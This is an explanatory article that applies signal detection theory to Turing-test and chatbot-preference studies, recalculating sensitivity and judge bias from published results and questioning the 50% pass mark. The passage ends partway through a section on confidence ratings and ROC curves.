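# Separating judge bias from machine ability in human-likeness and human-preference evaluations

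## Why does the share of machines judged human not measure the machine alone?

Human-likeness evaluations ask people to decide whether a text or a chat partner is human or machine. Human-preference evaluations ask people which of two machine-written answers is better. Both produce a percentage that depends on the judges as well as the machine, though readers tend to treat it as a property of the machine alone. In a human-likeness evaluation, judges who readily answer "human" will give almost any machine a high score, while suspicious judges will give the same machine a low score and also mistake many real humans for machines.

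Psychologists have used signal detection theory since the 1950s to study yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. It can separate two influences on such a percentage, giving one number for how well the judges tell humans from machines and another for how readily they answer "human".

### Three kinds of evaluation

The oldest design is the party game in Turing's (1950) *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. An interrogator in a separate room puts typed questions to a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In modern versions of this side-by-side game, the interrogator questions a machine and a human, called the witnesses, and has to pick the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human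 Than Real Humans*, a 2026 announcement of one such study, reports a 73% win rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

A simpler design uses one witness instead of two. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each interrogator chatted with one witness for five minutes and then said whether it was a human or an AI. The pass rate for a kind of witness is the share of its games in which the interrogator called it human. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, had a pass rate of 54%, compared with 67% for the human witnesses. Studies in which people label written passages as human or machine have the same structure, but without the conversation.

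In a preference vote, people judge which answer is better, not whether a human wrote it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes that the left one is better, the right one is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The votes are used to produce a public ranking. Judge bias is harder to separate from machine ability in these votes than in an imitation game, which has a correct answer because one witness is human. Nobody has the correct answer to which of two poems or two recipes is better.

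Jones and Bergen note that a system might do well because it imitates humans expertly or because the interrogators are credulous. As a check, they included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators called ELIZA human in only 22% of games, so they were not calling every system human. But this check doesn't show how much of GPT-4's 54% came from good imitation and how much from a general willingness to say "human". Separating the two requires a model of how a judge reaches a verdict.

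### Evidence, two curves and a cut-off

Signal detection theory treats a judge's overall impression of how human a witness seemed as a single number on a scale of evidence. After a chat, that impression might combine a typo, a decent joke, a vague answer about a home town and one oddly polished paragraph. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps, smells a trace of perfume and sees a faint outline. The observer combines these cues into one quantity, the strength of the evidence that a person is there.

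The number varies from trial to trial even when the kind of witness stays the same. Some humans write stiffly, a machine sometimes gets an easy question, and judges sometimes get distracted. In the model, a plot of how often each number occurs for human witnesses is a bell curve. The plot for machines is another bell curve, further to the left if machines seem less human on average. Where the two curves overlap, either kind of witness can give the same impression, so a judge relying only on that impression will make mistakes.

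The judge still has to answer "human" or "machine". In the model the judge does this with a cut-off, the criterion, and answers "human" whenever the evidence lies above it. Treat the human as the signal that the judge is trying to detect, and each trial has one of four outcomes:

| | Judge answers "human" | Judge answers "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| **Witness is human** | Hit | Miss |
| **Witness is a machine** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

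Each row adds up to 100%, so two numbers describe the whole table. The hit rate is the share of humans that the judge calls human, and the false-alarm rate is the share of machines that the judge calls human. The machine's pass rate in a one-at-a-time test is the false-alarm rate, so a report that gives only the pass rate leaves out the hit rate.

Both rates rise when a judge becomes more lenient, which moves the cut-off to the left, and both fall when the judge becomes stricter. The hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the curves overlap less. This is why we can recover both separation and cut-off from the two rates.

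The recovery requires converting each proportion to a value called z. On the standard bell curve, which has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, z is the point on the horizontal axis with that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of 1 and about 16% to the left of −1, so z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. Any spreadsheet can do the conversion.

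Now put the zero of the evidence scale halfway between the two curves and measure distances in standard deviations. Call the distance between the centres d′ (read "d-prime") and the position of the cut-off c. The human curve then has its centre at d′/2 and the machine curve at −d′/2. The share of each curve to the right of the cut-off gives the corresponding rate:

z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c

z(false-alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c

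Subtracting the second line from the first removes c, and adding them removes d′. What remains are the two standard formulas, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out with instructions for computing them:

**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

**c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]**

Sensitivity, d′, is 0 when the judge cannot tell the two kinds of witness apart, and it grows as the curves separate. A value below 0 means that the judge called machines human more often than they called humans human. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the judge notices a difference but mislabels it, which is reversed sensitivity. The criterion, c, is 0 for a judge with no leaning, negative for one who leans towards "human" and positive for one who needs strong evidence before saying "human".

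In a worked example from Landy's chapter, an observer scores 47 hits in 60 signal trials (78.3%) and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials (35%). The z values are 0.784 and −0.385, so d′ is 1.169 and c is about −0.2, a mild leaning towards "yes". Landy gives the criterion as 0.385 because he measures it from the centre of the noise curve, not from the midpoint between the two curves. Conventions differ in other ways too, so anyone comparing published criteria has to check them first. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors drop the minus sign, which makes a lenient judge's c positive instead of negative. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a recent paper on when language models act, keeps the minus sign, so positive values mean caution. Some studies of machine text treat the AI as the signal, and relabelling their outcomes so that the human is the signal leaves d′ unchanged but reverses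 the sign of c.

When judges make no errors of one kind, the hit rate is 100% or the false-alarm rate is 0%, and the z for that rate is infinite. A common fix is to add half a trial to each of the four cells before computing the rates. In Landy's example, this would lower d′ only slightly, to 1.147.

### One machine, two verdicts

Suppose that two panels of judges question the same machine and the same human witnesses, and are equally good at telling the machine from the humans (d′ = 1). The first panel tends to answer "human" (c = −0.5), while the second is reluctant to (c = +0.5). From these values, we can use the formulas to calculate how often each panel will judge the machine and the witnesses to be human.

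| | Lenient panel (c = −0.5) | Wary panel (c = +0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans judged human | 84% | 50% |
| Machine judged human | 50% | 16% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1 | 1 |
| Result if 50% means "passed" | Passed | Failed |

For the lenient panel, z(84%) − z(50%) = 1 − 0 = 1. For the wary panel, z(50%) − z(16%) = 0 − (−1) = 1. The machine produced the same conversations for both panels, and both distinguished it from a human equally well. But a researcher who looked only at the share of machines judged human would conclude that the machine passed with the first panel (50%) and failed badly with the second (16%).

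Judges who call a machine human 50% of the time are guessing only if they also call humans human 50% of the time. Jones and Bergen prefer the 50% rule to the 30% mark that some discussions take from a forecast by Turing, who expected that by the end of the century an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. They call the 30% mark arbitrary and say that 50% is better justified because it indicates that interrogators are no better than chance at identifying machines. That is true on machine trials alone, but the lenient panel in the table is not guessing, because its members call humans human 84% of the time and the machine human only 50% of the time.

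The same formulas also give more extreme cases, in which a fixed pass mark fails a perfect imitator or passes a fairly clumsy one. When a machine has d′ = 0, no judge on the panel can tell its conversations from a human's. The wary panel calls both this machine and real humans "human" 31% of the time, so the machine fails. A machine with d′ = 2 is fairly clumsy, but a panel that leans far towards "human", with c = −1, calls it human exactly 50% of the time, so it passes. The same panel calls real humans "human" 98% of the time.

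A machine's pass rate depends on two unknowns, d′ and c. A rate of 50% fits d′ = 0 with c = 0, d′ = 1 with c = −0.5, d′ = 2 with c = −1, and every combination in between. Only verdicts on human witnesses, from the same judges under the same conditions, can settle which combination is right. Turing originally made such a comparison when he asked whether the interrogator would err as often with the machine as with the man, but the fixed pass mark dropped it.

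Accuracy also depends on the judges' leaning, not just on their ability to tell humans from machines. With equal numbers of humans and machines, both panels in the table have the same accuracy, 67%, only because they lean equally far in opposite directions. A panel with the same d′ of 1 and a criterion of −1.5 would call 98% of humans and 84% of machines human, and its accuracy would drop to 57%. Stanislaw and Todorov list both the proportion of correct answers and the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate among the measures that mix sensitivity with leaning.

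Real judges' cut-offs seem to move over time. Jones and Bergen suspect that interrogators mistake more humans for machines as they come to expect more of AI, which would explain why their human witnesses were judged human only 67% of the time. This is a conjecture about a single experiment, and Chatbot Arena provides stronger evidence because its visitors judged the same models for more than a year. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

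Like "human", "both are bad" is an absolute verdict that requires the voter to have some standard in mind. Chen and colleagues model the voter as pressing the button when even the better answer falls below a threshold. They found the rise within the same voter on the same pair, and it persisted after they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, so a drift in the judges is by far the most likely explanation. Chen and colleagues point out that the threshold need not have changed, since a voter who reads more closely and notices more flaws would also press the button more often. In either case, someone who tracked only the "both are bad" votes would have concluded that models that had not changed were getting worse.

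### Origins and assumptions

Acoustics Today (2021) traces the theory to engineering work at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal signal detectors. The theory mattered to engineers because, for example, a radar operator who reports every blip as an aircraft will never miss one, so a count of hits alone would make that operator look excellent. Spike Tanner, David Green and John Swets applied the theory to human hearing and vision, and Green and Swets's 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the standard account.

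Researchers have since found the distinction useful outside radar. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This usually happens because their criterion changes, not because fatigue makes them see less well, so a remedy meant to help them see faults better would fail. Stanislaw and Todorov also cite radiologists, whose puzzling disagreements over the same X-ray arose because some were readier than others to report disease.

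Applying the model to chatbots requires three assumptions. The first is that a judge's evidence lies on one scale. Conversations are richer than blips, and more of a human trait does not always make a witness seem more human. Jones and Bergen's interrogators often justified an "AI" verdict by saying that the witness was forcing a persona or was too informal. The model can still fit such verdicts if the scale represents the judge's final impression, in which overdone slang counts against the witness. It fits less well when judges apply separate rules, such as automatically answering "machine" after any suspiciously fast reply and weighing the evidence only in other cases.

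The other two assumptions are that both curves have the normal bell shape and that they have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal spread as particularly doubtful for some tasks, and there is reason to doubt it here because a few hundred strangers probably differ from one another more than a few hundred runs of one model with the same instructions do.

When the two curves have unequal spreads, d′ depends partly on the judge's leaning, which it was supposed to exclude. Suppose the machine curve has a spread of 1 and the human curve a spread of 1.5, with their centres one unit apart. A judge who puts the cut-off at the centre of the machine curve calls 50% of machines and 75% of humans human, and the formula gives d′ = 0.67. A stricter judge, who puts it at the centre of the human curve, calls 16% of machines and 50% of humans human, and the formula gives d′ = 1. The measured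 sensitivity rises by half although the curves are the same.

Yes-or-no verdicts cannot test the model's assumption about spread. They supply two rates and the model has two unknowns, so it fits any pair of rates strictly between 0% and 100% perfectly, whether or not the model is true. Testing the assumption requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings, which can be used to draw the ROC curve, a plot of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. A d′ computed from a single pair of rates is therefore an estimate that relies on untested assumptions. It is most trustworthy when the groups being compared have similar criteria, because the criterion then has little effect on the comparison. It is still much better than the raw pass rate, which includes the full effect of the judge's bias even when every assumption holds.

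### Texts, ability and leaning

Even when all the assumptions hold, d′ depends on the judges as well as the machine. Suppose a chatbot always types curly quotation marks in a chat where people type straight ones. A short program could separate its messages from human messages perfectly, but judges who have never noticed the habit may have a d′ of 0. If they were told about it, their d′ would rise sharply, even though the machine had not changed.

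A human-likeness score can reflect three things: how much the machine's texts differ from the humans', how well the judges notice and interpret those differences, and how readily the judges say "human" on a given amount of evidence. This readiness, the judges' leaning, shifts with how many machines they expect and which mistake they would rather avoid. Computing d′ removes the leaning, but it doesn't separate the texts from the judges' ability, because d′ measures how far apart the human and machine texts seem to the judge, which depends on both.

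In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) use terms from the study of information processing to distinguish two ways a machine may escape detection. In a failure of encoding, the machine's output overlaps so closely with human output that no observer could do better than chance. In a failure of readout, the output contains information that could identify the machine, but the interrogator misses it. A failure of encoding would be a strong result about the machine, while a failure of readout is mostly a result about the interrogator, and a sharper interrogator might overturn it. Landy's chapter describes an older version of the idea, the ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the evidence. Comparing people with that ideal gives their efficiency at the task.

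The gap between judges can be very wide. Zhao and colleagues showed people pairs of short written answers, one by a human and one by OpenAI's GPT-5, and asked them to pick the human's. The human judges' d′ was 0.27, barely above chance. When GPT-5 judged the same kind of pairs, its d′ was 2.01. Researchers who used only human judges might well have concluded that the answers were nearly indistinguishable.

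"Texts" here includes what the human witnesses write. A bored volunteer who types one-word replies moves the human curve towards the machine curve and lowers d′, even if the machine is unchanged. In a live conversation the interrogator also influences the texts, because witnesses respond to the questions they are asked. Small talk was the most common strategy in Jones and Bergen's experiment, used by 36% of interrogators. Interrogators who asked about logic or mathematics were right in 78% of their games. This is a correlation, and more perceptive people may simply choose better questions, but part of an interrogator's skill is plausibly in asking questions that reveal differences small talk would not.

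## What do one-at-a-time tests show once judges' leaning is separated out?

One-at-a-time tests usually include human witnesses, so researchers often publish both rates needed to calculate d′ and c, even when the headline result is only the machine's rate. The best-known live-chat tests date from 2023 and 2024, and their models are long obsolete. The results are still worth recalculating because the tests made 50% a common pass mark, and because the two rates together support a different conclusion from the machine's rate alone.

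### The tests of 2023 and 2024

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest of these tests, an online game built by AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company. In one month, more than 1.5 million people held over 10 million two-minute chats, guessing after each one whether their partner was another player or a bot. The bots ran on several language models and had invented life stories and typing delays, and some were instructed to leave the chat when offended. Players recognised 73% of their human partners and 60% of the bots. Jannai and colleagues describe the 60% figure as not much higher than chance.

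Players called 73% of the humans human (the hit rate) and 40% of the bots human (the false-alarm rate), so they recognised 60% of the bots. The z values for the two rates are 0.61 and −0.25, which give d′ = 0.87 and c = −0.18. The players leaned slightly towards "human", which made them look worse at spotting bots than they were. A judge with the same d′ and no leaning would recognise 67% of the humans and 67% of the bots.

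Jannai and colleagues also looked at 26,000 chats with bots in which someone commented on spelling. Players recognised only 54.7% of those bots, perhaps because they took typos as proof of a human. If so, they probably also recognised more of the humans who made typos, and the typos would have shifted their leaning towards answering "human" without making them worse at telling bots from humans. Confirming this would require knowing how often players recognised human partners in similar chats.

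In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) gave interrogators five minutes and had them only ask questions, whereas players of the AI21 game also had to convince their partner that they were human. They recruited volunteers through social media and tried 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings. The most successful prompt told GPT-4 to be young, sassy, terse and careless about spelling. Interrogators called this witness human in 49.7% of 855 games, and they called human witnesses human in 66% of 793 games, which gives a d′ of 0.42. With a prompt borrowed from the AI21 game, the same model passed in only 21% of 43 games, for a d′ of 1.22. A d′ for GPT-4 therefore applies only to the prompt used.

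For the 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen adapted the winning prompt and recruited 500 paid participants through Prolific, an online platform for research. Each person played one game. About a hundred served as human witnesses, and each of the others questioned one witness, either a human, GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 or ELIZA.

| Test | Machine | Humans judged human | Machine judged human | d′ | c |
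|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues, 2023 | Various bots | 73% | 40% | 0.87 | −0.18 |
| Jones and Bergen, 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | 66% | 49.7% | 0.42 | −0.20 |
| Jones and Bergen, 2023 | ELIZA | 66% | 22% | 1.18 | +0.18 |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | GPT-4 | 67% | 54% | 0.34 | −0.27 |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | ELIZA | 67% | 22% | 1.21 | +0.17 |

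The two experiments gave similar results for GPT-4, and the results are even closer when we compare only participants' first games. The 2023 volunteers could play as often as they wanted. In their first games, they judged humans to be human 63% of the time and GPT-4 with the best prompt to be human 51% of the time, which gives a d′ of 0.31. The Prolific participants, who played only one game each, had a d′ of 0.34.

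Subtracting the first games from the 2023 totals leaves rates of about 68% and 43% for later games, a d′ of roughly 0.6. Jones and Bergen found that accuracy rose with practice on both human and machine witnesses. A change in leaning alone cannot explain this, because it would raise accuracy on one kind of witness and lower it on the other. Practice may have improved the interrogators, but those who played more games may also have been better from the start.

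Jones and Bergen computed d′ in 2023 to compare interrogators with each other, rather than machines with humans. Their appendix gives each interrogator a separate d′, calculated after adding half a trial to each cell. For the 47% of participants who played only once, this d′ can take only two values, 0.67 for a correct verdict and −0.67 for a wrong one, so it reproduces raw accuracy on a different scale.

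### The case for 50%, and against it

Before the 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen registered that GPT-4 would count as passing if its pass rate did not differ significantly from 50% and ELIZA's was significantly below 50%. Both conditions held. This definition suited their aim of finding out whether people online can reliably recognise a machine. They knew that "no significant difference" might also mean that an experiment was too small or that participants were guessing, and they included ELIZA partly to rule this out. They also noted that interrogators who called GPT-4 human were 73% confident on average, so these interrogators were probably not guessing.

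A score of 50% is the chance level only for judges with no leaning toward answering "human" or "machine". These interrogators judged humans to be human 67% of the time, so a machine indistinguishable from a human would have scored about 67%. GPT-4 scored 54%, 13 points lower, and GPT-3.5 scored 50%, 17 points lower.

The 13-point gap is less certain than the published statistics suggest. Jones and Bergen report that humans passed significantly more often than GPT-4 (z = 2.42, p = 0.017), which on its own would contradict the idea that interrogators could not tell them apart. But that figure seems to come from comparing humans with GPT-3.5. The percentages and group sizes imply that interrogators called 68 of 101 humans, 54 of 100 GPT-4 witnesses and 51 of 101 GPT-3.5 witnesses human. On those counts, the same test gives z = 2.42 for humans against GPT-3.5 but z = 1.93 (p = 0.054) for humans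 against GPT-4, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The 95% interval for GPT-4's d′, calculated from the same counts, runs from about 0 to 0.7. The 2024 experiment is therefore too small to show whether interrogators could tell GPT-4 from a human.

The 2023 experiment is much larger, and its result is not borderline. The machine passed 49.7% of the time, compared with 66% for humans. That difference gives z = 6.63 (p < 0.001), and the 95% interval for d′ is about 0.30 to 0.54, though the true interval is probably a little wider because some people played several games. So the interrogators could tell this machine from a human, though not well, even though its pass rate was almost exactly 50%.

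Jones and Bergen recognized much of this in 2023. They pointed out that a witness who said nothing might score 50%, because interrogators would have to guess, and they described a stricter test in which the machine must pass as often as humans do. None of the machines they tested met it. They cautioned that the stricter test may be unfair, since a machine has to deceive and a human only has to be honest. That worry is reasonable if the test is meant to judge the machine's intelligence, but it is irrelevant to whether interrogators can tell machines from humans, which is what "indistinguishable" means.

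A rule that requires only no significant difference from 50% is also easier to satisfy in a smaller experiment. A machine passes with 41 to 59 "human" verdicts in 100 games, or with 8 to 17 in 25 games, which is 32% to 68%. The check with ELIZA wouldn't reveal this problem, because a pass rate near 22% is significantly below 50% even with 25 games.

Sometimes a machine passes under both rules. The 2025 conference version of the study by Jones and Bergen adds a replication with undergraduates, who judged a later model, GPT-4o, to be human in 77% of games and judged human witnesses to be human in 71%. These rates give d′ = −0.19 and c = −0.65. If the groups were as small as those of 2024, a d′ of −0.19 would be well within the range of chance, so most likely these students could not tell GPT-4o from a human. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) report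 a difference in the same direction among people who only read transcripts of such games. Jones and Bergen have softened their claim about the original experiment and now say it demonstrates a pass only "on some interpretations".

### Where the cut-off lies

In the 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen assigned interrogators to witnesses at random, and nobody knew in advance which kind they would get. The interrogators therefore can't have arrived with different leanings, even though the values of c, taken at face value, mean that they leaned towards "human" with GPT-4 (−0.27) and GPT-3.5 (−0.22) and towards "machine" with ELIZA (+0.17).

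The difference arises because c is measured from the point halfway between the human curve and the machine curve, and each machine has its own curve. ELIZA's curve lies far to the left, so its halfway point is further left than GPT-4's. The same cut-off can therefore be to the left of the halfway point for GPT-4 and to the right of it for ELIZA.

We can avoid this by measuring from the centre of the human curve, which all three comparisons share. That centre lies d′/2 above the halfway point, so:

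**cut-off relative to the human curve = c − d′/2 = −z(hit rate)**

The interrogators answered "human" whenever a witness seemed no more than 0.44 standard deviations less human than the average human witness. This cutoff is the same whether calculated from the results for GPT-4 (−0.27 − 0.17 = −0.44), GPT-3.5 (−0.22 − 0.22 = −0.44), or ELIZA (0.17 − 0.61 = −0.44).

The three values must agree because they all take their hit rate from the same 101 games with humans, so their agreement isn't evidence that interrogators applied one standard to every witness. Random assignment does support that claim, but only for the standard interrogators started with. In 2023, some interrogators told Jones and Bergen that ELIZA seemed "too bad" to be a current AI, which suggests that a strange enough conversation could change how they weighed the evidence.

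The choice of zero affects general claims about judges' leaning. Jones and Bergen write that the 2023 participants had a general bias towards "AI" verdicts. Measured by c, that bias appears in their games with ELIZA (+0.18) but not in those with the best GPT-4 prompt (−0.20). Measured relative to the human curve instead, the cut-off is −0.41 in both cases, close to the 2024 figure of −0.44. For the AI21 game it is −0.61, so its players judged a larger share of humans to be human.

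### Why a third of the humans fail

In 2024, interrogators mistook a third of the real people they talked to for machines, which Jones and Bergen attribute to rising expectations of AI. Once machines write well, coherent writing no longer proves that a witness is human. In the model, the machine curve has moved to the right, and interrogators have moved their cut-off to the right in response.

An experiment with voices supports this explanation. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played the same 40 human recordings to two groups of listeners. Listeners called 81% of the recordings human when they heard them alongside generic AI voices (d′ = 1.30), but only 62% when they heard them alongside clones of real voices (d′ = 0.10).

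Wary judges may not be the whole explanation for chat, because human witnesses can be unconvincing too. Jones and Bergen found that some of their 2023 volunteers amused themselves by pretending to be an AI, and Jannai and colleagues describe imitating bots as a prevalent strategy in their game. Such pretending moves the human curve to the left, which lowers the hit rate even if the judges don't change. The value −z(hit rate) can't distinguish wary judges from unconvincing humans, because it measures the distance between the cut-off and the human curve, and either may have moved. In 2023, Jones and Bergen also suspected that participants thought few humans were online, and that people particularly dislike being fooled by a machine.

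### Texts, posts and teammates since 2025

More recent studies have applied the same design to written passages and to partners in group chats. For the *TURING* corpus, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) collected 500 texts in ten genres, half of them by humans, and had 214 people label them. Yan, Jin and colleagues (*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, 2026) placed AI agents in small online teams without telling the human members, then asked 786 participants whether each teammate was human or AI. Shen, Fan and colleagues (*Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, 2025) showed news items and social media posts to 785 people.

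Two smaller studies also provide usable figures. Fiedler and Döpke tested 63 university lecturers on academic passages, and Ramos (2026) quotes both rates from that experiment in a systematic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, 37 children judged texts and several kinds of picture.

| Study | Items | Humans' items called human | Machines' items called human | d′ | c |
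|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | Texts in ten genres | – | – | 0.46 or slightly more | Slightly towards "human" |
| Yan and colleagues | Online teammates | 67% | 62% | 0.12 | −0.37 |
| Shen and colleagues | Text-only social media posts | – | – | 0.87 | Towards "human" |
| Fiedler and Döpke, in Ramos | Academic passages | 64% | 43% | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| *Children’s susceptibility* | Texts and pictures | – | – | −0.08 | Towards "human" |

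The d′ for the TURING corpus is calculated from the judges' accuracy, which was about 59% over 7,943 judgments. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, a judge with no leaning who is right 59% of the time has a d′ of 0.46. A judge who leans needs a higher d′ to reach the same accuracy, but Kalashnikova and colleagues found only a slight lean, which raises d′ very little.

The teammate study comes much closer than GPT-4's 50% result to showing that people can't tell AIs from humans. Yan and colleagues report a d′ of 0.117, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.257. This interval rules out all but a very small sensitivity, whereas the 2024 interval for GPT-4 extended to 0.7. It does not establish that sensitivity was zero, and the same participants rated the AIs as seeming slightly less human on average than their human teammates (5.10 against 5.40, p < 0.001).

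The participants' leaning is harder to estimate, because 16% of the answers were "not sure". The table leaves these answers out. Yan and colleagues effectively counted them as "not AI", which gives a c of −0.54. Counting them as "not human" instead would give −0.10. The leaning may therefore be strong or almost absent, depending on what "not sure" means, but sensitivity stays between 0.09 and 0.12 in all three cases.

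Yan and colleagues describe the tendency towards "human" as slight, based on a different measure of leaning, β. This is the ratio between the heights of the two curves at the cut-off. A value of 1 indicates no leaning, and they found 1.065. But β is a poor measure of leaning for the machines that are hardest to recognise, because the two curves then almost coincide. They have almost the same height everywhere, so β stays near 1 wherever the judge puts the cut-off.

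The study of posts, by contrast, understates how well its judges did. Shen and colleagues say that participants did "slightly better than random guessing", with an average d′ of 1.64, but a judge with that sensitivity and no leaning would be right 79% of the time. The d′ was 2.83 for social media posts that combined text and images, which often didn't match, and 0.87 for text alone.

The children's d′ is below 0, which the researchers report as significant (p = 0.02). But they chose a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, after seeing that the children had scored below chance. A two-tailed test would double the p-value to about 0.04. The result is weak evidence for reversed sensitivity, though the children's tendency to take AI content for human work fits the pattern in the other studies.

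All five groups leaned towards "human", at least slightly. For text, sensitivity was low but mostly above zero, and specialists sometimes do far better. The common summary that people "perform at chance" understates their ability a little in several of these studies, and it omits the leaning.

### What accuracy leaves open

Ramos reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people are generally unreliable at recognising AI content, with accuracy mostly near chance. The review compares studies by the share of correct answers, which doesn't separate low sensitivity from strong leaning. Its confidence intervals also use the number of raters as the sample size, not the number of judgments. If 100 raters each judged 50 texts and were right 59% of the time, the interval would still run from 49% to 68%, and the study would count as compatible with guessing.

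One result in Ramos's review measures accuracy on machine translations only, not overall accuracy. Alkhofi asked 20 university language instructors to identify machine translations, and they recognised only 28%, which Ramos lists as significantly below the 50% expected from guessing. But that comparison doesn't show whether the instructors could tell machine translations from human ones, because that also depends on how often they called human translations human. They called 72% of the machine translations human. If they also called 72% of human translations human, they had no sensitivity and a strong leaning towards "human". If they called 90% of human translations human, their d′ was 0.70 and they could tell the difference fairly well.

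Even a proper overall accuracy leaves a lot open. *Bot or Not?* is a public quiz run by Claire Hardaker and Georgina Brown, and Lancaster University's *Text editions* (2026) describes the version in which people label 15 hotel reviews as human or AI. By July 2026 the site had recorded 7,066 completed quizzes with a mean accuracy of 64.8%. On equal numbers of human and AI reviews, three quite different panels would all have about this score:

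| | No leaning | Trusting | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews called human | 65% | 95% | 35% |
| AI reviews called human | 35% | 65% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| d′ | 0.76 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| c | 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |

A website that used the suspicious panel to filter reviews would remove 95% of the fakes but also 65% of the genuine ones. With the trusting panel, it would keep nearly all the genuine reviews and most of the fakes.

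The quiz also draws each visitor's 15 reviews at random from a bank of 400, so the mix of human and AI reviews varies. A visitor who answers "human" every time could in principle score anything from 0 to 15. This variation averages out over thousands of quizzes, but it makes an individual's score hard to interpret.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Mean accuracy was 60.7% in February 2026, after 589 quizzes, and rose to 64.8% after an article in the *Guardian* brought in thousands of new participants. The newcomers may have been better at spotting AI text, or they may just have had less of a leaning. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, a panel with a d′ of 0.76 is right 61% of the time when c is 0.8 in either direction and 65% when c is 0.

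The same applies to comparisons between media. Lancaster University's *Original editions* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 69.8% for short speech recordings and 54.6% for singing voices. It cautions against concluding that one medium is easier to judge than another, because the items and participants differed. The participants' leanings may have differed too.

Hardaker and Brown have also begun to test live conversation through a fictional dating app. Lancaster University's *Turing text editions* reports that participants in the pilot recognised 17 of 18 AI partners. The conversations between two humans were still incomplete in July 2026, so nobody yet knows how often participants would mistake humans for AI. Their d′ would be about 2.9 if they judged 90% of humans to be human, but 0 if they also judged 17 of 18 humans to be AI. Lancaster University is withholding any comparison until the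 human conversations are complete.

Language models also judged their partners in the pilot, and their bias was extreme. They answered "human" all 36 times, so they were right about all 18 human partners and wrong about all 18 AI partners. Their hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 100%, so they showed no sensitivity to the difference. A researcher who had tested them only with human partners would have reported perfect accuracy.

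### The 50% rule in 2026

Researchers still use 50% as a pass mark. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine spoken-conversation systems. They had 397 people listen to recorded dialogues and decide whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. They cite Jones and Bergen for the rule that a success rate above 50% would suggest listeners cannot distinguish a system from a human. The nine systems' success rates ranged from 7% to 31%.

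The choice of threshold didn't change that verdict, because every system would also have failed a comparison with humans. Listeners called the second speaker human in 87% of the English dialogues between humans and 70% of the Chinese ones. Even a system called human 31% of the time has a d′ of about 1.0 when compared with the lower of these rates.

But it could matter for the next generation of systems, because the rule sets the same threshold for two languages in which listeners accept real humans at very different rates. A system that reached 50% would have a d′ of 0.52 in Chinese but 1.13 in English, which is nearly as high as ELIZA's in 2024. An English system that scored slightly above 50% would still count as indistinguishable from a human.

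## What do confidence ratings and ROC curves add?

A yes-or-no verdict shows only which side of the judge's cut-off a text fell on, while a confidence rating also shows roughly how far from it the text fell. Researchers can use ratings to calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate at several cut-offs and check whether d′ stays the same when the cut-off moves.

### Several cut-offs from one set of ratings

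Suppose that judges rate 100 human texts and 100 machine texts on a four-step scale. The numbers are invented:

| | Surely machine | Probably machine | Probably human | Surely human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human texts** | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| **Machine texts** | 25 | 30 | 25 | 20 |

The researcher can now choose which ratings to count as "human". The judges rated each text only once and their own cut-off never moved, but the four steps can be split in three places:

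| Ratings counted as "human" | Human texts called human | Machine texts called human | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "surely human" | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | +0.55 |
| "Probably human" and "surely human" | 70% | 45% | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| All except "surely machine" | 90% | 75% | 0.61 | −0.98 |

The machine's pass rate is 20%, 45% or 75%, depending on a choice made after the experiment. Sensitivity stays near 0.6 throughout.

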